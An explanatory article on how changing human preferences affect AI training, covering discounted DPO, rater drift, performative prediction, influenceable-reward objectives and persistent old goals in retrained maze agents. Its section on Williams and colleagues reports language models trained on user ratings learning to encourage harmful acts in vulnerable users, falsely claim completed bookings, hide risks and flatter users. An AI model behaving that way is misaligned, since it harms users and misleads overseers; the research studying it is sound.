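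Writing the reward as r(x, a), with no date, assumes that preferences don't change. Suppose an email assistant can open a reply with "Dear Ms Jones" or "Hi Anna". If 700 old comparisons favour the first and 300 recent ones favour the second, the best-fitting reward difference is log(700/300), or 0.85 in favour of "Dear Ms Jones". The result would be the same if people had always been split 70 to 30. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference function, even though timestamps are often available.

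### Giving older comparisons less weight

Son and colleagues use those timestamps in a method called Non-Stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. The reward becomes r(x, a, t), where t is the time step of the comparison. If the present is step T, the aim is to learn r(x, a, T) from comparisons made at steps 1 to T − 1. NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight, so it minimises

Σ γ^(T−t−1) × (−log σ(h))

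where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest comparison has a weight of 1, one that is 20 steps older has 0.36, and one that is 60 steps older has 0.05. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into ordinary DPO.

The table shows what these weights do to 100 steps of data, with equal numbers of comparisons in each step, if preferences change suddenly.

| Step at which preferences change | New preferences' share of the data | Their share of the weight (γ = 0.95) |
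|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

The new comparisons outweigh the old ones after about 14 steps. Discounting also reduces precision if nothing has changed. For a simple average, 100 steps weighted this way give about as much precision as 39 unweighted steps.

### What the regret bound says

Son and colleagues prove a limit on how badly NS-DPO can do if preferences don't move too far. Let θ*_t be the parameters of the best policy at step t. The bounded-drift assumption is

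Σ ‖θ*_{t+1} − θ*_t‖ ≤ B_T

The left side is a path length, like the one in dynamic regret bounds, and the drift can be one large jump or many small steps. Regret here is measured only at the present, as the expected reward of the best current policy minus that of the trained policy, both scored by current preferences.

With n comparisons, d features describing each response, and γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)), the regret is very likely to be at most on the order of

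d × √B_T × n^(−1/4)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Four times as much drift doubles the bound, and it takes 16 times as many comparisons to halve it. Standard methods for unchanging rewards have bounds that shrink as n^(−1/2), so four times as many are enough.

The theorem assumes a limited number of comparisons per step, so n can grow only as time passes, and B_T may grow too. The bound shrinks towards zero only if B_T grows more slowly than √n. If preferences move by the same amount at every step, the bound grows, and more data does not guarantee success.

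The proof covers only simple policies that score a response by a weighted sum of its features, not full language models. It also assumes that the developers know B_T, which is hard to know in advance because it depends on how people's preferences will change.

### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tried a small artificial problem with eight parameters and 20 comparisons per step. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually for 33, and then stayed fixed again. The path length of the preferences was about 3.1, for which the theorem's formula gives a γ of about 0.94. The exact value hardly mattered, since NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Training only on a recent window of data eventually did about as well, but longer windows did worse because they included conflicting choices.

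They then trained a language model, Llama-2-7b-chat, on three datasets with 100 time steps each:

- Survey opinions. The preferences moved gradually from the answers of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The 10,000 comparisons used only responses on which the two countries clearly differed.
- General instructions. One reward model, PairRM, chose the preferred response until step 51, 66 or 81, and another, ArmoRM, chose it afterwards. The two disagreed on between 50% and 100% of the 10,000 training comparisons.
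- Helpfulness and safety. The labels switched from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety, either suddenly or gradually, over 15,000 comparisons.

The baselines were ordinary DPO, a variant called IPO, and DPO with the time step written into the prompt. The researchers measured how often each trained model ranked new pairs according to the latest preferences; random guessing would score 50%.

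On the survey opinions, NS-DPO scored above 60%, while the methods that ignored time scored about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference. On the general instructions, NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally well when the two reward models disagreed on at most 70% of comparisons. When they disagreed on more and the switch came late, NS-DPO led by up to 20 percentage points. With a gradual move from helpfulness to safety, it led by more than 10 points. When preferences did not drift, NS-DPO matched DPO, so the loss of precision did not visibly hurt performance with that much data.

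In the helpfulness tests, the researchers set NS-DPO's γ using the known date of the change, an advantage that a real developer would lack. Their formula was γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − t_cp), where t_cp is the step at which the labels switched. For a switch at step 81, γ would be about 0.76, and even the last comparison before the switch would have a weight of only 0.004.

The tests simulated all the drift by changing reward models or opinion groups, so none of it came from people changing their minds. The results therefore support discounting old comparisons when they are known not to match current preferences, but they don't measure how often that happens.

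### How much real preferences change

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Such votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

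Virtual drift, with visitors asking harder questions, could have explained part of the rise. But the rise was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers, who did not have the prompts themselves, controlled for the prompts' recorded features, including language, length and difficulty. When they compared each voter's votes over time, the rise was 1.90 points a month, although they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote.

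Choices between the two answers were much steadier. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell during 2023, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024. This would happen if voters came to expect more of any answer without changing their view of which was better. Bradley-Terry and DPO learn from such choices, so discounting the 2024 comparisons might have helped little. However, the average could be flat because opposite changes in different pairs cancelled out, and tastes could still have changed on a narrow matter such as how to open an email.

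Labels that mark a single response as acceptable or unacceptable go out of date more easily, because the standard behind the same label was stricter in 2024 than in 2023. Weighting labels by age corrects for this only crudely. Chen, Zheng and Zhu instead estimated each month's change in strictness from other pairs of unchanged models, much as anchor items are used to detect a change of judge. Subtracting that change cut the average trend for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

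Koren (2010), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied a longer record of more than 100 million dated film ratings, made by about 480,000 Netflix customers between 1999 and 2005. The customers' tastes changed, and so did their use of the scale, with the average rating jumping from about 3.4 to above 3.6 stars in early 2004. Koren tried giving old ratings exponentially less weight, as NS-DPO does with comparisons, but predictions improved as the discount became milder and were best with no discount.

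Koren got better predictions by keeping all the ratings and modelling how each customer and film changed over time. Customers had kept many of their old tastes, and old ratings also helped to reveal which films appealed to the same people. The average customer had rated only 208 films, so few ratings could be discarded.

*Streaming Recommender Systems* (2016) estimates how fast such changes happen. In a model fitted to film ratings, the correlation between users' tastes and their own past tastes halved in 3.12 years. If each time step in NS-DPO were a month, γ = 0.95 would halve a comparison's weight about every 14 months, nearly three times as fast. But opinions about what an AI system should refuse to do may change at a different rate from tastes in films.

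### Inconsistency and outdated responses

People also contradict themselves without any lasting change of mind. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On contested cases, 10 to 18% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice. If each answer were independent, someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would contradict themselves about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice. On cases where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the larger study gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time.

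Ordinary training data may be even noisier. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in one dataset, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Discounting older answers can make this problem worse because it leaves fewer answers to average over.

Comparisons can also become outdated when models improve. Translation companies, for example, train on corrections that human editors made to an older system's output. *StalePO* (2026) explains that the corrected text is typically worse than the current system's output in most respects but better in a few. The editors were right to prefer their version to the old one, and presumably still would. But a newer system trained on their corrections may learn to imitate both the improvements and the dated text around them.

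### A prohibition missing from recent data

Suppose the email assistant works for a shop and has 100 weeks of comparisons. In some comparisons from the first 20 weeks, a person asked for another customer's address, and the annotators always preferred a refusal. The assistant then stopped giving out addresses, so nobody compared such replies again. With γ = 0.95, the newest of these comparisons now has a weight of 0.017 and the oldest 0.006. The prohibition still applies, but the comparisons that support it have almost no weight because no new ones were collected once the assistant complied.

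No later comparison contradicts the prohibition, so the assistant could in principle satisfy both the old comparisons and the new ones. However, training on one subject can change behaviour on another. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 3,000 random examples from a collection of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers rather than comparisons, but none of it was meant to teach the models to comply with harmful requests.

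The examples that changed the models' parameters the most did the most damage. Many were short-answer tasks whose expected answers were much terser than the model's usual style. When the researchers instead chose examples that changed the parameters moderately, the rates rose only to 5.8% and 4.9%.

### Tying the model to earlier behaviour

A more direct remedy is a retention term, which penalises the new model for departing from earlier approved behaviour. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, give a general formula. Leaving out an optional term for stored memories of past preferences, the loss is

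L_t(π) + λ × R(π, π_earlier)

L_t measures how poorly the model π fits current preferences, R measures how far it has moved from earlier approved policies, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. One method, COPR, computes targets from the best policies of earlier stages and keeps the model close to them during new training. Another, CPPO, changes the weights in reinforcement learning to balance improvement against stability.

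DPO already has a constraint of this kind, because τ keeps the model close to its reference model. But the reference model can also be out of date. Son and colleagues trained theirs on the preferred responses from the same dataset, apparently without giving older responses less weight.

A retention term preserves an assistant's earlier behavior, even when that behavior is no longer wanted. Let z describe how the assistant opens its emails, from 0 for always "Dear Ms Jones" to 1 for always "Hi Anna". The shop used the formal opening until week 80, and now wants the informal one. If the loss is (z − 1)² + λz², where λz² is the retention term, it is lowest at z = 1/(1 + λ). The assistant moves 80% of the way to the new convention when λ = 0.25, but only 20% when λ = 4.

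Recent comparisons contribute nothing to the loss for the addresses, so only the retention term remains and the assistant keeps refusing at any positive λ. In this simple case, a small λ would let the greeting change and still preserve the refusal. In a real model the two behaviours share parameters, and a λ small enough to let the greeting change may be too small to preserve the refusal.

In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, a personal assistant's picture of its user is a moving average of the user's past values, so it goes out of date if the assistant learns slowly. The assistant may then also pull the user back towards those old values, influencing the preferences it is supposed to follow.

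### Why age cannot decide

The shop should therefore forget its old comparisons about greetings and keep those about addresses, even if the same person made both on the same afternoon. Every choice of γ gives both the same weight, so γ can't distinguish between them. A single λ for the whole model has the same limitation.

The order of the data is also a poor guide to whether a change in preferences is an improvement. In the tests by Son and colleagues, the labels shifted from helpfulness to safety, so giving the latest ones more weight made the model safer. If the labels had shifted the other way, the same weighting would have favoured the more helpful answer to a question about how to rob a shop. Whether that was an improvement would depend on who had changed the labels and why.

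Developers can sometimes record the reason for a preference separately from the preference itself. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, existing feedback can become outdated when the company changes its safety policies. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told VentureBeat in *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that a policy might already have evolved by the time staff finished discussing its details. The company therefore also scores responses with written rules. For some dangerous requests, one rule is that the response should decline, and another is that it should include a brief apology. If OpenAI no longer wanted the apology, it could change that rule and leave the refusal rule alone, whereas old comparisons between refusals would mix the two. OpenAI acknowledges that rules are harder to write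 for subjective qualities, such as what makes a good essay.

Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest a similar separation inside the model, keeping safety constraints in frozen layers and helpfulness preferences in small modules that developers can update. They also note that most existing methods try to prevent forgetting but do little about conflicts between old and new values. Someone would still have to decide which values belong in the frozen layers.

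The shop can take a sample of the comparisons that have no recorded reason and show them to people again, as with the spam filter's old messages. It should ask some of the questions twice, a week or two apart, to find out how often people contradict themselves even when nothing has changed. If a quarter of the new answers differ from the old ones, that may be ordinary inconsistency when the matter is contested, but when the questions are about giving out addresses, something has probably changed. The shop should find out what before it retrains the assistant.

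## When the system changes what people want

If people now reject the email openings they used to prefer, the assistant may have changed their preferences. Someone who reads hundreds of its emails could come to like whatever style it uses. New comparisons would then partly reflect the assistant's influence, and NS-DPO would reinforce that influence because it gives recent comparisons the most weight.

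*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should aim for when its actions can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a fault in each.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can either show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want the videos at first, but seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original view. The table shows how he rates each action.

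| | Push | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unconvinced Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Convinced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings that Bob gives at the time of each action. Bob rates the first push −100, because he is still unconvinced, and each later push +100. Over H steps, constant pushing totals 100(H − 2) and leaving him alone totals 10H.

| Steps | Always push | Always leave alone |
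|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Pushing scores higher whenever there are more than two steps. Before he is convinced, Bob would rate ten pushes at −1,000, but his opinion at that point counts only for the first push.

### Dynamic rewards and normative ambiguity

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function R. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects their ratings, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition rule becomes

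T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

so an action can change the person as well as the world.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the person's preferences in every cognitive state they could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because he would never want a push while unconvinced but would always want one once convinced.

Real drift can become virtual drift when a film viewer's mood is observed. Adding Bob's cognitive state to the data would do the same, so one fixed rule could describe all his ratings. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this leaves open which ratings should count. If the system uses the rating Bob gives at each moment, it will still push him.

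### Eight objectives

Each objective below counts a different version of Bob's judgement. The third column applies when Bob starts out unconvinced and there are more than two steps.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob's case | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step, as he is then | Push | Favours turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Push | Ignores every earlier objection |
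| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, applied to every step | Leave alone | Can lock in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Leave alone | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Leave alone | Rules out good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
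| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Misses later harm, and would keep pushing a Bob who was already convinced |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of Bob, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Designers may choose badly, and serving one version can still turn Bob into another |
| ParetoUD | That of every version Bob could become | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

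Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences to optimizing final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading it. Training can therefore reward a model for flattering or misleading them.

Real-time reward is the sum of R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) over all steps. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks come close to maximising this sum, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. The sum treats ratings from different versions of a person as if they were on the same scale, so maximising it can lead to a policy that every version rejects. Suppose a person rates inaction at 5 and a push at 0, but after a push rates everything 20 points higher. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet over ten steps, nine pushes followed by one inaction earn 185, while ten inactions earn 50.

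Unconvinced Bob could rate the first push far below −100 to reflect how bad he thinks conversion is, as a defender of real-time reward might suggest. But convinced Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and each would keep adjusting his ratings to outweigh the other's forever.

Initial reward replaces θ_t with θ_0, the person's state when developers learned the reward function. This protects Bob if he was unconvinced at the time. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps pushing him toward conspiracy theories, even if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model regularly may not help, because a locked-in Bob gives the same ratings each time.

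They also give an example of lock-in from a cooperative cooking game. The human player likes delivering plates but would come to like handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximised the player's initial reward would have a reason to block the player from the onions, even when using them would raise the score.

Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from their starting preferences. In another example, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, and continues to do so even after he rates every further step at −10.

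ParetoUD takes the most cautious approach. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable, which means that every version of the person rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD chooses one that no other passing policy beats for one version without being worse for another.

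This objective does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob, however, each push lowers the unconvinced Bob's total by 110 compared with inaction, so the objective allows only inaction.

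The same caution can prevent help that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energised she will want the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no objective based only on those numbers can produce both results. Designers would have to add a judgement about which kind of influence is acceptable.

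### What a shorter horizon fixes

The real-time system leaves Bob alone if it plans only one or two steps ahead, because that is too short to make up the reward it loses on the first push. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps. A long horizon can make influence almost inevitable, which Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the change. In these cases, if the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, real-time reward favours the change over a long enough horizon.

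Some influence increases a system's reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so optimizing one step ahead favors it, while optimizing further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon adopted to reduce clickbait might also lead a recommender to learn to make viewers addicted.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching during the session. Such a system chooses one video at a time, but each retraining teaches it how its own later recommendations affect total watch time. Carroll and colleagues show that, if predictions are accurate and conditions are stable, repeated retraining leads to the best policy for the whole session. The system therefore effectively plans over whatever period its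 measure of success covers.

### Predictions that change their own target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a related problem in which a model's predictions affect the outcomes it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, D(m) is the data that people produce when model m is in use. Each retraining finds the best model for the data that people produced under the previous model.

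A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error of any model on the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that results from its own deployment.

Suppose a video site predicts the share p of conspiracy videos that viewers like Bob will click on, and promotes the videos more when p is higher. The true share is

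0.45 + 0.3p

The site first predicts 45%, based on data from before it promoted the videos. Promotion then raises the true share to 58.5%, so the site retrains and predicts 58.5%. The next true shares are 62.6% and 63.8%, and the process converges on 64.3%, where the prediction is correct and the model is stable.

The optimal prediction, however, is 75%. The true share is then 67.5%, so the prediction is too high, but its average squared error is 0.225, lower than the 0.230 at the stable point. The extra promotion makes clicks more common, and so easier to predict. *Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes learning, which fits a model to people's existing behaviour, from steering, which changes that behaviour. In this example, moving from the stable to the optimal prediction lowers the error only by steering.

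Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly a change in the model changes the data. The other two numbers describe the loss function: γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. It is 0.3, and each retraining removes 70% of the remaining distance to the stable point.

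If people react too sharply to predictions, retraining may never settle. For example, drivers might avoid a road whenever it is forecast to be busy and crowd onto it whenever it is forecast to be clear. The forecast would then alternate between the two and be wrong every time.

Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is well behaved and predictions have little effect. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can also converge on the worst possible model. This happens in the video example if the true share is 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining then settles on 50%, where the squared error is 0.25, although predicting 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.20.

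### Settling on people the system has changed

At the stable point of 64.3%, the site's predictions match what viewers do, so a detector that monitors prediction errors raises no alarm. The gap between prediction and behaviour was 13.5 percentage points after launch, 4 after the first retraining and about 1 after the second. But the model stopped changing because its viewers had changed to match it, and they now click on 64.3% of the videos, up from 45% without promotion.

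Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed agents should keep learning, and they count user engagement among the reward signals such agents can use. But if the recommender has changed what users want, learning from their engagement may only complete that change.

Showing viewers some old videos again could reveal that their tastes had changed, but not why. To find the cause, the site could compare these viewers with similar ones who never received the promotions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer its participants. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) extends the idea to data streams and aims to detect drift caused by a model's own predictions.

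Data from existing users can also be misleading about everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the sample come to behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. It also finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data. Under this assumption, viewers in the video example would go back to clicking on 45% of the videos if promotion stopped. Real viewers might stay convinced, and a DR-MDP can represent this because a person's cognitive state can carry over from one step to the next.

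### Language models trained for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to influence the people who rate it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

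- Therapy. Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. The model learned to do so.
- Booking. The booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Advice. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
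- Politics. The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case because the model gained by changing what users did and how they felt afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable, by including background details that suggested these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group and to give the other 98% appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly show this. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, and after training with only 2% vulnerable users, there was no difference in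 scores.

Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon would increase manipulation. The experiments also involved no real users, although companies train on ratings from real people, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

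El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found similar effects when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In election campaigns, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

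### Changes in real people

Experiments show that conversations with AI can change what people want, at least in the short term. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made this choice right after the conversation, so the result alone doesn't show that the change would last.

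*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that emotional conversations increased people's stated demand for future AI companionship by 7.5 percentage points. Demand was also higher after repeated conversations than after a single one, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. To test attachment without relying on self-reports, they also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. On average, participants were not significantly more likely to do so with an AI designed to seek a relationship than with one designed to avoid it. The researchers warn that rising demand could reinforce itself.

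People may also change how they judge the alternatives to an AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found this effect over time. If a person starts to find friends tiring, an AI can seem better by comparison without having improved.

Williams and colleagues show a model learning to exploit its users' ratings, but they simulated the users and chose how those users would react. The experiments with people show real changes in what participants want, but don't show a model learning to cause those changes because doing so brings it reward.

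### Whether acceptable trade-offs are enough

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for a person whose preferences change. Designers can restrict a system to clear improvements, which might make it useless, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, which they may get wrong. They would face this choice even with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences, since the analysis already assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each action changes the person.

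Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends, pupils and patients without a complete theory of how to weigh a person's present wishes against their future ones. An AI system might do the same. But they acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because a company may profit from influence that is bad for its users.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should set limits on it. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Their proposed system tries to improve the person's wellbeing, but only through policies that meet certain constraints. One limits conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values. Another, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person would regret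 the course of events when looking back at the end.

Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob because, once convinced, he looks back with approval, just as he does under final reward. Kanwal and Tran also want preferences to rest on accurate beliefs and to be protected against manipulation, and those constraints would have to protect him instead. Each constraint requires a way to measure what is happening inside a person and a limit on how much change to allow. Someone would have to decide how much looser that limit should be for Diana's trainer than for Bob's video site.

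## Retraining an agent on a new goal: the maze experiments

After correcting a system's specified objective, designers would normally retrain the system and check that its score recovers. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether retraining also removes the previously learned goal. Their agents learned the new goal but kept much of the old one.

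### Coloured shapes in a maze

Each agent moves through a maze of 8 by 8 squares, which it sees as a small colour picture. In basic training, the maze contains one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns 1 point and ends the episode, and every other step subtracts 0.1 points. Each episode uses a new maze and lasts at most 200 steps.

The goal objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), making 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and retrained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. They first analysed the resulting 108 agents, 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage. Further agents, trained with a worthless second object called a distractor, brought the total to 298.

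To test each agent, the researchers put two objects in each maze and counted how often the agent reached each one first, or reached neither. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to pursue. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

### What the agents preferred

Basic training never showed the agents two objects at once, so they could have chosen erratically between them. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model of human preferences. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs that weren't near ties. The agents therefore had fairly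 consistent preferences, even in mazes unlike those they had trained in.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent trained only on red crosses lacked those preferences. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents when the researchers compared them with agents whose first goal lacked the relevant feature.

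When the two goals shared a feature, retraining strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and made the new feature harder to learn. For example, an agent that already pursued one kind of red object was retrained on red crosses. It then valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably, but order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

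When the designers changed the goal, the agents' scores often dropped and then recovered quickly. In some cases the scores didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. A drift detector monitoring the score would then have missed the change.

### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They call the method latent policy gradients. It represents each agent by ten hidden (latent) numbers instead of the 4.8 million parameters in its neural network.

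The hidden numbers give each colour and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. If an agent meets objects a and b, the chance that it reaches a first is

P(a) = e^(v_a)/(e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither. With only the goal g in the maze, the formula becomes P = e^(v_g)/(e^(v_g) + 1).

The method then simulates training by adjusting the hidden numbers in small steps to increase

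J = P + τ × h(P)

where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P). This second term is largest when P is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming certain to reach the goal. J peaks when the goal's value is 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops at a value of about 1.43, which gives the agent an 81% chance of reaching a goal that is alone in the maze.

Training on one goal also changes the value of other features. For feature f, the change is

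(1.43 − v_g) × K(f, g)/K(g, g)

The bracket is the distance between the goal's value and its target, and K measures how similar two things are to the network. When the goal is a red cross, K(g, g) is 12.57, and K between the goal and crosses, red, and blue is 8.47, 4.10, and −0.60 respectively. Crosses therefore gain about twice as much value as red, and blue loses a little.

The values are never reset, so a second stage starts from those at the end of the first. Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters, including the similarities, τ and a common starting value, and used the same 57 for every agent.

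### One agent in the model

The table gives the values that the fitted model implies for the agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. It also includes an agent trained only on red crosses for comparison.

| | Before training | After blue diamonds | After red crosses as well | Red crosses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | −0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −1.05 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 | −0.75 |
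| Red | −1.11 | −1.16 | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| Cross | −0.27 | −0.58 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| **Blue diamond** | −1.57 | 1.43 | 1.17 | −1.80 |
| **Red cross** | −1.38 | −1.74 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The second stage raised the value of a red cross from −1.74 to 1.43, but lowered the value of a blue diamond only from 1.43 to 1.17. The second stage had no blue diamonds, so the agent lost no reward by continuing to value them.

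Both agents give a red cross the same value and would get the same score in the second-stage mazes. But if a maze contains a red cross and a blue diamond, the model predicts that the retrained agent will go to the blue diamond 38% of the time, compared with 3% for the agent trained only on red crosses. It also predicts that the retrained agent will prefer a blue cross to a red one, by 64% to 29%, even though a blue cross was never its goal.

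The model also reproduces the effect of a shared feature. After training on red diamonds, an agent already gives a red cross a value of −0.04, so retraining on red crosses has to raise that value less. Crosses end up with a value of only 0.28, compared with 1.15 for red. In the opposite order, crosses end up with 1.30. Brown and Young compare this with blocking in animal learning, where an animal that has learned to expect food when a light comes on learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

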